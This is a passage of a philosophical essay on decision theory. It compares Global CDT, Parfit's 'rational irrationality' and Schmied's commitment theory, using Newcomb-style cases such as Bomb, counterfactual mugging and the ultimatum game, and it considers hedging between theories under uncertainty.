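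McDougal defends the separate evaluations by considering two possibilities. If Jack's motive doesn't determine what he does, he can keep it and leave anyway, so staying is just his own failure. If the motive does determine what he does, he could leave only by having a different motive, which would have spoiled his day. That loss would be too great for leaving to be the right act. *Global consequentialism* (Greaves 2020) also defends the view against the charge of inconsistency.

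The second half of McDougal's defence doesn't carry over easily to predictors. Jack's motive keeps improving his visit for as long as he has it. The hitchhiker's disposition to pay has already got her rescued by the time she reaches the city, and losing it there would do her no harm that a causal theorist recognises. By that standard, she should lose the disposition and keep the $1,000. What was best for her in the desert then conflicts with what is best for her in the city, but the two are not inconsistent.

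In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) would count, when evaluating an act, those of its consequences that depend on the agent's disposition. That might help with Jack, but it doesn't obviously give the hitchhiker a reason to pay, because her rescue is not a consequence of anything she can still do.

Adams preferred a form of the objection that is harder to answer. If someone knowingly does the wrong thing, and his moral theory approves of the motive that made him do it, he doesn't seem to take the word "wrong" seriously. Similarly, a hitchhiker who follows Global CDT might hand over the money, agree that this is irrational, and be pleased to be the sort of person who does it. It is then unclear what she thinks is bad about being irrational.

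### Schmied's objections to Global CDT

Schmied accepts that Global CDT reproduces many of FDT's recommendations but thinks it loses much of FDT's appeal. A single idea guides FDT's followers, which is to act as one would have precommitted to act. MacAskill replaces this idea with separate verdicts about personalities, dispositions and rules.

This is partly a matter of taste, and a causal theorist may see the collection as more accurate. But Global CDT also can't reproduce some important recommendations. Like the causal cohesive rule, it doesn't favour cooperating with a twin, or one-boxing when the prediction was made before the agent was born, because the agent's disposition influences neither the twin nor the prediction.

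Schmied's more serious objection is about counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin or a digit of pi. Once the woman knows the result, being disposed to pay is worth −$100, just as paying is. Evaluating something larger than an act makes no difference if she relies on what she now knows. Schmied concludes that Global CDT fails in situations that people didn't anticipate when they formed their dispositions.

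But an ordinary coin causes the same trouble once she has seen how it landed. The trouble depends on when she evaluates the disposition. A defender of Global CDT can say that a disposition to pay was the best one to have before she learned the result, but not that this gives her any reason to pay now.

### Making oneself irrational

Parfit offers a second way to separate the judgements that requires no new focal points. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that a robber threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. Parfit suspects that the robber will kill them all anyway, to avoid leaving witnesses, so he takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He soon begs the robber to go ahead, giving his love for his children as the reason. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only leave.

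Taking the drug was rational, because it was Parfit's best chance of saving the family, but his acts while it lasts are irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". MacAskill objects that the phrase suggests that the same act is both rational and irrational, when really an irrational act results from a rational disposition. The objection to the phrase is fair, but MacAskill isn't disagreeing with Parfit, who applies "rational" to taking the drug and "irrational" to what he does under its influence.

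On this approach, if the woman in Bomb could have taken a drug, before the prediction, that would make her choose Left no matter what, it would have been rational to take it. If she then had the bad luck to see a bomb, she would still choose Left and burn to death, and that choice would be irrational. The cohesive theorist's calculation explains why she should have taken the drug, but it doesn't show that she should act as though she had taken it when she hasn't.

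### The great commitment

Schmied develops this idea into what he calls commitment theory. Everyone agrees that committing oneself in advance would sometimes help, so he invites his readers to make a single general commitment today: whenever an earlier commitment would have been useful, they will act as if they had made it. He calls this "the great commitment". He leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, and uses commitment theory to work out how we should "force our future selves to be irrational".

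Schmied retells Bomb* from the point of view of someone who made the commitment long ago. She weeps, curses Omega for its one mistake, and reaches for the harmless box, but she can't bring herself to take it because that would betray her past self. She never decides that burning to death is rational. Schmied thinks this kind of loyalty is psychologically possible, though he regards it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep it up when her life was at stake. He compares it to resolving at night to get up early, and then doing so although you don't feel like it.

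Schmied claims that commitment theory gives the same practical recommendations as FDT, without requiring anyone to believe that they can change the past or that absurd choices are rational. He also says that making the great commitment is good by definition, which seems too strong. Suppose the woman makes the great commitment today, knowing that Omega tossed a coin yesterday and it landed tails. Tomorrow Omega will ask her for $100. The great commitment requires her to pay, because committing herself to pay would have been worth $4,950 before the toss. But she already knows that the coin landed tails, so committing herself today to pay can only lose her $100.

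She could limit the commitment to cases where making it is still useful. That version is hard to object to, but it doesn't give the same advice as an updateless theory, because it leaves out coins she has already seen land and digits of pi she already knows. Commitment theory therefore does better than Global CDT on Schmied's own test only in its unlimited form, which isn't guaranteed by definition to be good.

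One of Schmied's readers asks, half seriously, whether they have just committed themselves to demanding $9 in every $10 ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Someone known to reject anything below $9 should be offered $9, because a selfish proposer would rather keep $1 than nothing. But if both players have committed themselves to getting at least $9, both get nothing. Which commitment would have been good depends on what other people have committed to, and the great commitment doesn't settle this. Schmied deliberately leaves such details open, and he describes working them out as the task of commitment theory.

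He doesn't regard commitment theory as the final truth. In the introduction to his essay series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he calls it the starting point for discussion and argues that the full view needs metaphysical commitments that he believes are true.

### Whether to give up the word "rational"

In a comment on Schmied's essay, Wei Dai objects to letting standard theory keep the word "rational". Dai is unsure exactly what the word means, but thinks it is central to what we mean by how people should act. Dai therefore thinks it would be a mistake to accept that we ought to make our future selves irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account, on which people do what is rational at all times. Dai considers finding such an account a main goal of this family of theories, and more important than making their recommendations easier to accept.

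Schmied suggests a compromise in which rationality has two facets, one belonging to decision theory and the other to commitment theory. He points out that people already classify theories along two dimensions, by how they suppose that an option is taken and by whether they update. Dai asks whether there is any reason to think of rationality this way besides making the view more palatable, and worries that a concession made to persuade people will cause more confusion later.

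The compromise also doesn't seem to help someone who has to choose. In Bomb*, one facet favours Right and the other favours Left. The woman can't take both boxes, so she needs to know which facet matters more, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Classifying theories along two dimensions avoids this problem because each theory still gives one answer.

Meacham has a different reason to keep verdicts about acts, because his case for the theory rests on their intuitive appeal. If the theory didn't cover what Eve should do with each piece of apple, he couldn't argue for it on the grounds that it allows her to stop.

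Brad Hooker defends rule consequentialism in a similar way. His main argument is that it fits our considered moral convictions, and he doesn't start from the goal of producing as much good as possible. Someone who defends a rule this way can answer the charge of rule-worship. She isn't abandoning her own goal when following the rule does less good, because that goal was never her reason for accepting the rule.

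The same defence makes Meacham's theory more vulnerable to Bomb. He can't dismiss an intuition about an act by saying that strategies are what really matter, because intuitions about acts are his evidence for evaluating strategies. He has to count Bomb as evidence against the theory and weigh it against the cases that favour it. Bomb doesn't refute the theory, since every rule discussed so far has some verdict that is hard to accept, but few of those verdicts are as hard to accept as the theory's verdict in Bomb.

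### Someone who never committed herself

If everyone agreed about what the woman should do and disagreed only about whether to call it rational, the dispute would be verbal. We can test whether it is by varying whether she has committed herself to taking Left. We assume that Omega made its prediction after any commitment, that she now sees a bomb, and that the evidential version of the cohesive rule prescribes Left.

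| Her situation | Cohesive theory | Global CDT and Parfit | Commitment theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never made a commitment | Take Left | Take Right | Take Right, if only real commitments count |
| She made one but can still break it | Take Left | Take Right | Take Left, though it is irrational |
| She made one and cannot break it | No choice left to judge | No choice left to judge | No choice left to judge |

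The last row is the only one in which the disagreement is just about words. She will take Left regardless of how anyone judges that choice, and the commitment can count as worth making under all three approaches.

In the second row, commitment theory and cohesive theory recommend the same act but disagree about whether to call it rational. Both disagree with Parfit about what she should do. If the drug began to wear off while she was in front of the boxes, Parfit would want her to take Right, whereas Schmied's commitment theorist would want her to be loyal to her past self. Wanting her to be loyal may not be compatible with calling the act irrational. If her loyalty gives her a good enough reason to burn, the act seems rational, and if it doesn't, she should take Right.

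The first row is the most revealing, because almost everyone who finds a bomb will be in it. Someone who has never heard of Omega has made no commitment and would take Right, which is why Omega put the bomb in Left. Cohesive theory still tells her to take Left. Schmied's theory gives the same advice only if it also covers commitments she never made, but then it loses the advantage of asking her only to keep commitments she has made. If it covers only real commitments, it agrees with FDT only for people who have already made one.

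Restricting the theory to real commitments also brings back the excuse that Meacham rejected. Suppose Eve is in the garden, has made no commitment, and can't make one. On commitment theory, as on standard theory, she should then eat the whole apple. A defender can say that she would have been fine if she had made the great commitment, but she didn't, and the question was what she should do without it. Schmied would probably reply that nearly anyone can make the commitment on the spot. That may be true of Eve, who has the rest of the apple ahead of her, but it doesn't help the woman who is already looking at the bomb.

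She may also be unsure which theory is correct. Another of Schmied's readers argues that this uncertainty alone should make her take Right, because nobody can be confident enough in a decision theory to burn to death for it. Suppose burning is as bad as losing $1 billion. Taking Left is then better by just under $100 if the cohesive rule is correct, and taking Right is better by almost $1 billion if standard theory is correct. If she weights each theory by her credence in it, she should take Left only if she is more than 99.99999% confident in the cohesive rule.

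The same method has the opposite effect when she sees a million dollars in a transparent box. By the evidential cohesive rule, taking B alone is better by $979,000, while by standard theory taking both is better by $1,000. She should then leave the $1,000 if her credence in the cohesive rule is above about 0.1%. Hedging between the theories would therefore give many people the two verdicts they find most attractive. But it requires her to compare an average over everything that might have happened with a loss she can see, and a defender of either theory could deny that the two can be measured on the same scale.
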